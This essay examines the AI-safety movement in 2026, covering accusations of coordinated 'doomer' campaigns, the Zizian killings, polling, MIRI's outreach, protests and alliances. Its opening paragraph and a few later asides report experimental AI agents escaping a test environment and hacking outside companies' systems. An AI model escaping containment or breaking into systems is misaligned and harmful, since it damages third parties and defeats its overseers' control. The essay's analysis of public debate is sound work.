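The suspicion returned more strongly in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. Two days later a Democrat and a Republican in the House each introduced legislation on AI safety. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

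Wang (2026) argued in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that the incident, the letter and the resignation were used in a premeditated effort to win public support for a slowdown. The article appeared in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper. Much of its evidence concerns Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, two nonprofits that helped organise the letter. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, has had an EA Forum account since 2015 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. The other, Steven Adler, donated to a political committee funded largely by Anthropic through another group. Both members of Congress had received donations linked to Anthropic.

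These ties are real and make it likely that the organisers knew many of the same people, but some are weaker than they look. Hedley worked at Longview in 2024 and 2025, after the FTX fund had collapsed in 2022. Wang also counts Adler's former employer, the Roots of Progress Institute, as an EA connection, but the institute exists to promote technological progress. Coxon doesn't fit the theory well, since he accused the company whose money Wang traces.

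More importantly, ties of this sort cannot establish premeditation. That would take a plan or a message written before the incident. Without one, the dates fit an ordinary explanation equally well, which is that something alarming happened and people who already worried about AI responded within a week. They surely coordinated to some extent to gather 1,300 signatures, as every campaign does.

Concealment would be more damaging, but the evidence points against it. The letter named both nonprofits as its supporters, and Encode lists its funders. By contrast, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a November 2026 investigation by an AI watchdog group, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had likely taken money to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts gave no sign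 of being paid for. One did, and it named Build American AI, a group connected to Andreessen and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The payments are inferred, but the allegation concerns hidden sponsorship, whereas Wang built much of his case from what people had published about themselves.

### The "doomer cult"

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, Andreessen described the AI-risk movement as an apocalyptic cult and suggested that some of its experts were paid to be pessimists. David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's AI adviser, later spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that, as warnings about AI spread online in September 2026, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI.

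The administration then took up the theme. On 14 September Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and compared them to the Russia investigation and his impeachments. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, told Fox News the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) describes officials casting effective altruists as the enemy.

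The fullest version of the charge is in a memo that circulated in the White House the following week. An outside political adviser to Trump wrote it to portray effective altruism as fringe and cultish. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and describe it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The adviser claimed that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families". The memo also covers veganism, abortion and rights for digital minds, and names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the network's builders.

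The claim about a pipeline is partly true. EA donors paid for much of the field, and Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky. But funding research doesn't make its conclusions false, and the 2026 incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies were real. Afterwards, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who don't all belong to one movement, also called for slower development.

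The memo is weak evidence of a cult because it lists unpopular beliefs. A person can care about shrimp and still be free to leave the group at any time and disagree with anyone in it.

The people making these accusations have financial or political interests in AI. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. Trump has tied his presidency to a stock-market boom, data-centre building and a race with China. A Democratic donor who told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous had also invested in an AI company. These interests are a reason to check the claims carefully, but they don't make them false, just as Anthropic's interest in rules that burden its rivals wouldn't make its warnings false.

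The campaign did expose a practical weakness. Amodei has repeatedly said he is not an effective altruist, and his sister has also rejected the term, but opponents applied it to them anyway. White House officials had already advised against a meeting with the president because, one of them told Curi and Caputo, Amodei was "a little too weird". Fair or not, a spokesperson with visible ties to the community should expect the same treatment.

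### Killings and the question of rates

The word "cult" is more justified for a small group that reporters call the Zizians, after the online name of its best-known member. Its members met largely through rationalist circles in the San Francisco Bay Area. Six people died between 2022 and 2025 in incidents linked to the group.

In November 2022 tenants in Vallejo, California, allegedly attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, with blades. Lind survived and shot one of them dead, and prosecutors charged two others. Around New Year somebody shot dead Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another associate, at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 an attacker stabbed Lind to death before he could testify about the first attack, and prosecutors charged a man with his murder. Three days later a shoot-out at a traffic stop in Vermont killed David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, and one of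 the two people in the car. In August 2025 federal prosecutors said they would seek the death penalty against the surviving occupant. At that point nobody had been charged over the Zajkos' deaths and none of the other cases had come to trial, so the accounts of who did what were still allegations.

The group had broken with the community well before the first death. In November 2019 several members in masks and robes blocked the way into a site where the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, was holding an event. Police arrested them, and rationalists afterwards warned one another about the group. This history counts against the idea that the community sheltered the group. But the members had found one another through the community, and they took some of its ideas, including theories about never giving in to threats, to extremes that most rationalists reject.

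Brennan, a rationalist, based the 2025 essay *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* partly on interviews with people who had been in or near such groups. Brennan argues that Yudkowsky's Sequences seem to promise an art of thinking that will transform the reader's life and help to save the world. Some newcomers arrive hoping for this, and are easy to recruit when somebody offers a more extreme version. The risk grows when a small group lives and works together, loses touch with outsiders and believes that everything depends on its success. This explanation is plausible, and it is more useful than the label "cult" because organisers can act on it by encouraging people to keep outside friends and ordinary jobs.

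The title's "so many" is harder to establish. Doing so would take a count of cases, a count of members and a similar population for comparison, and nobody has all three. The American homicide rate in this period was about six per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, a community of 10,000 would see about six killings in a decade. The Zizian episodes had four victims, not counting the two associates who died. Well-educated people commit far fewer killings than average, so four may still be unusually many. But all four deaths are linked to one tiny group, which makes them closer to a single event than to four signs of a violent culture. Reporters also look harder for a murderer's ties to rationalism than for ties to a hobby club.

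A few cases can still show that something is possible, how it came about and how institutions reacted. The same limits apply to the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, which PauseAI condemned. Almost any organisation would have condemned it, so a better test of PauseAI is whether its organisers remove people who talk of violence before anyone acts. Critics sometimes point to Yudkowsky's support for a treaty that would allow military strikes against countries that build forbidden AI. Brennan answers that governments have weighed such risks since 1945, and enforcing a treaty is plainly different from attacking somebody's house. But a frightened listener who has just been told that everyone will die may not distinguish between the two. Unlike a research community, which can choose its members, a mass movement cannot screen everyone who comes to a march, so it would face this danger even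 if no rationalist helped lead it.

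## What polls, protests and coalitions show

### A worried public with other priorities

By the autumn of 2026, campaigners no longer had to convince most Americans that something was wrong with AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults in late September, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, compared with the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk in the *Politico* poll.

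These figures seem to clash with a 2025 report by the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that studies public opinion on AI. According to Transformer, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group in that report. The results can both be right, because Quinnipiac asked about one danger on its own, whereas Seismic compared several. Someone who worries about unemployment, deepfakes and extinction will say yes to all three when asked about each separately, but may still rank extinction third.

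The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. About 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% expected extinction and included AI, or roughly one in thirteen of those who expected it. On these rounded figures, people who expected extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a leading issue.

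Both surveys predate the hacking incidents and resignations of July to September 2026, so priorities may have shifted since. But in late November, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours still thought the public did not care strongly enough. He wrote in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) that large majorities wanted AI developed more carefully, but that it was not yet extremely important to them.

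The public also wants a milder remedy than many activists do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A campaign for a slowdown would mainly have to mobilize people who already agree, but one for a permanent halt would have to change minds.

None of these polls covered who should lead a public AI movement. The closest question was AP-NORC's on political parties, and 39% answered that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well. That leaves room for a leader from outside the parties, but it doesn't show whether these people would accept a rationalist or anyone else in particular.

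### Experiments on the message

Experiments can isolate the effect of changing one part of a message. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three in 2025, with 10,800 participants altogether. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which still worried participants more. This finding weakens a common complaint from AI ethics scholars, that talk of extinction distracts people from discrimination and job losses. It doesn't settle the opposite fear, that talk of job losses will distract people from extinction.

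Hoes and Gilardi varied the message, but no published experiment appears to have varied the speaker's link to effective altruism. Much of the argument about leadership depends on what such an experiment would find. The design would be simple. Researchers would show everyone the same warning, attribute it at random to an effective altruist, a union official or an unaffiliated scientist, and then ask who agreed and who would sign a petition. Without such a test, nobody can say how much of the audience, if any, a speaker loses by being identified as an effective altruist.

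### MIRI goes to the public

MIRI is the best available example of insiders who tried to reach the public themselves. Its 2024 communications strategy aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI chose to speak bluntly to policymakers and general readers, and left protests and grassroots organising to others because it didn't think these suited its strengths.

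In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book entered the *New York Times* bestseller lists. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and *The Guardian*'s reviewer both praised its clarity, but the *New York Times*'s reviewer likened its digressions to being shut in a room with the most annoying students from college. Reviewers are not typical readers, but this complaint resembles insiders' criticism of how the community talks.

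A place on a bestseller list is evidence of a book's reach. The list compares its sales with those of other books that week, and some of the buyers presumably agreed with it already. To show that writing persuades people, somebody would need to ask readers what they thought before and after, or find people who acted differently because of what they had read. John Sherman, for example, told Transformer that he knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, and he now runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction. His case shows that the message can persuade an outsider, but not how often it does.

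It is harder to tell how much MIRI influenced Senator Bernie Sanders. He met Yudkowsky and Soares at its offices in February 2026. In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, according to a press release linked in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. Sanders had already called for a moratorium on new data centres two months before the meeting, and he has spent his career attacking billionaires, so he needed little encouragement to oppose those behind AI. Since the bill followed the meeting, MIRI may have helped to add superintelligence to his reasons.

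The sharpest rise in public support followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and news of AI agents hacking companies. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British branch within days, as Foot (2026) reports in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. The branch had been giving much the same warning since 2023, when two people attended its first protest. Its director, Joseph Miller, told Foot that the message had suddenly clicked. Campaigners can't control when hacking incidents happen, but a man who had just left an AI company was among the most effective messengers so far, which counts against the view that people close to the companies should keep quiet.

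Not everyone in the community accepts that the public should be involved. Katja Grace, known for her surveys of AI researchers, complained that some people around her see the public as a "wild and crazy god" that might do anything once awake. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) disagreed that involving the public was very dangerous. Two weeks later she proposed a membership group called Firebell, whose members would endorse a single statement that AI is a dire threat and an emergency, then spread the word by any means from dinner parties to ringing bells outside AI companies. Grace's *Memo* (2026) lists limiting "message drift" as one advantage of the fixed statement. But the statement has the same drawback as PauseAI's fixed list of solutions, because its drafters would keep much of the control.

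### Who turns up

Unlike polls, protests test whether people will give up an afternoon. Four protests from 2026 allow a rough comparison. The turnout figures come from Transformer, KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) and Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026).

| Protest | Organiser | Main demand | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
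| San Francisco, March | Stop the AI Race | AI companies' chief executives should commit to pausing if all the others do | Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred | Transformer |
| 50 US cities and campuses, 20 October | Irreplaceable | Freeze AI development while Congress writes rules | About two dozen in San Francisco | KQED |
| Place not reported, 21 November | PauseAI | A moratorium on advanced AI until there are verifiable safety measures and democratic controls | Around 1,000 | Mills |
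| London, 5 December | Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug | State controls on AI and on the growth of data centres | Hundreds | Mills |

The attendance figure for PauseAI's rally is unconfirmed. Mills doesn't say who counted, and the number may be the organisers' own estimate. PauseAI described the rally as its largest so far. Even if 1,000 people came, that is far fewer than the tens of thousands who had signed up in Britain alone.

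The October walkout shows that a long list of partners does not guarantee a large local turnout. It was organised by Irreplaceable, which climate activists, civil rights leaders and officials of national labour unions launched in August. The 18 partner organisations included National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement, but only about two dozen people came in San Francisco. A month earlier Stop the AI Race, one of the 18, had held its own rally in the city, and *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) also reported about two dozen people. So there is no sign that the extra partners brought a bigger crowd there.

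Turnout in San Francisco may have been unusually low. The walkout fell on a Tuesday, and New York or a large campus could have drawn many more people. But if all 50 sites had drawn two dozen, the national total would have been about 1,200, close to the number reported for PauseAI's single rally. Partner organisations lend a protest their names and perhaps mention it in a newsletter, but getting their members to attend takes local organisers, and Irreplaceable had existed for only about two months.

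The makeup of the crowds matters as well as their size. Transformer described the March crowd as mostly men and nearly all white, much like the respondents to the community's own surveys. The crowd's placards included a joke about graphics chips. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argued that talk of extinction would not get hundreds of people to a protest. That looked right in March, but if the November figure is even roughly accurate, his claim no longer holds, because PauseAI has always put extinction near the centre of its case.

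Small protests can also have effects out of proportion to their size, so turnout is a fair measure of a protest's popular support but not of its influence. Michaël Trazzi, who organised the March protest, had earlier spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office because he thought a brief rally put no pressure on a company. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, told Transformer that the public disliked Insulate Britain's tactic of blocking major roads, but that her organisation credits the group with making home insulation a prominent issue and helping moderate groups win policy changes. She added that violence can damage a whole movement.

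### Whether to join forces

McCoy and Sherman want people who fear extinction to work with campaigns about jobs, children's safety and data centres. McCoy told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the groups that have organised will shape what it passes. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than $75 million. People worried about extinction can't match that alone, but they could gain numbers by allying with unions and parents. McCoy also expects the people AI already harms to fight hardest.

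Sherman imagines a family in Ohio. The father dislikes his employer's new AI policies, a company is building a data centre behind the school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. These are all reasons to want AI restrained, and none requires a theory of superintelligence. Sherman himself fears extinction, but he thinks campaigners must take "side roads" to that subject.

His career also shows a risk of recruiting plain speakers. Soon after the Center for AI Safety made him its director of public engagement, clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. The center parted ways with him little more than two weeks after appointing him. Sherman said he regretted the language. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, other organisations are unlikely to be more tolerant of such remarks.

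Anton Leicht fears that a broad movement would drop the issue of extinction altogether. He expects popular demands, such as a moratorium on data centres, to displace the others, though they don't necessarily make good policy. He thinks AI safety's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. Minh Nguyen told Transformer that AI safety people and other opponents of AI have trouble agreeing on, for example, the water that data centres use. The issue did come up at the October walkout, where one placard read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

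Several alliances have tested Leicht's prediction. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes such as mass casualties. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it. More than a hundred people from film and television, including Mark Hamill and Jane Fonda, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, writing that the bill was about protecting everyone, not artists in particular. So these allies did not drop catastrophic risk. But Newsom vetoed the bill less than two weeks after signing two others that protect performers from unauthorised digital copies. Leicht could fairly call this a milder version of what he fears, since a politician can give one partner what it most wants and refuse the rest.

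In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The preamble lists dangers from unemployment to extinction, so they could sign for different reasons. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) brought in more organisations, including SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, parents' groups and PauseAI.

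People worried about extinction had helped to bring about the texts that united these alliances. Leicht's fear applies more to campaigns that others run, and there the record is mixed. Irreplaceable put extinction first. Its page for the walkout opens with seven quotations, five of them from current or former employees of AI companies, before it turns to jobs, climate and surveillance. By contrast, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the call for December's London march, mentions misinformation, copyright, privacy and the environment but not extinction. Pull The Plug had never adopted extinction as a cause, so it didn't abandon it, and some marchers carried placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us". But anyone who joined that march to prevent extinction was adding to the turnout for other people's demands.

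The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a newer alliance of more than 50 organisations, falls somewhere in between. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute co-founded it, yet it doesn't name extinction in any of its five streams of work. These cases suggest that alliances with outsiders can still address extinction, though an insider's involvement doesn't guarantee that they will. None of these alliances has yet had to bargain over the final text of a major law, which is when Leicht expects the trouble.

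AI ethics scholars have been the most difficult partners. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, Timnit Gebru and three co-authors objected that its letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms companies were already causing. But some groups that work on present harms, such as the Center for AI and Digital Policy, endorsed the 2026 declaration. An ethics group can evidently share a demand with the community without accepting its philosophy, at least when neither side has to endorse the other's reasons.

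### Partisans and paymasters

A coalition with unions and climate groups may also look like a left-wing campaign. The gap between the parties was already wide in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). PauseAI US is determined to avoid what happened to climate change, which American voters came to see as a partisan cause.

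The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, thinks this fear is misplaced for an issue that is already popular. He argues that President Trump retreated on tariffs under intense partisan criticism because the tariffs were unpopular, and that right-wingers who dislike Sanders still applauded when he attacked a surveillance-camera company. Lovely would fund groups on both sides. He chose examples that suit his case, and climate policy is an obvious counterexample. His argument is strongest for a slowdown, since most Republicans think AI is moving too fast. It is weaker for a halt, which would require Republican voters to give up more to avoid a danger that fewer of them consider very serious.

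A lack of money may explain some of the low turnout. Vael Gates, who founded the grassroots group Humans in Control, argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that such groups have received far too little funding compared with the rest of AI safety, and that the shortage makes them timid. Gates calls grassroots advocacy arguably the field's most underfunded area, given its urgency and potential. A former organiser could be expected to hold this view, and the groups themselves wrote most of the descriptions in the post. Still, the claim is consistent with donors' past preference for research.

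If Gates is right, it would be unfair to conclude from a protest by two dozen people outside OpenAI that the public won't march. These groups would also struggle to grow quickly without the community's donors, who could pay for local organisers and let them choose the demands.
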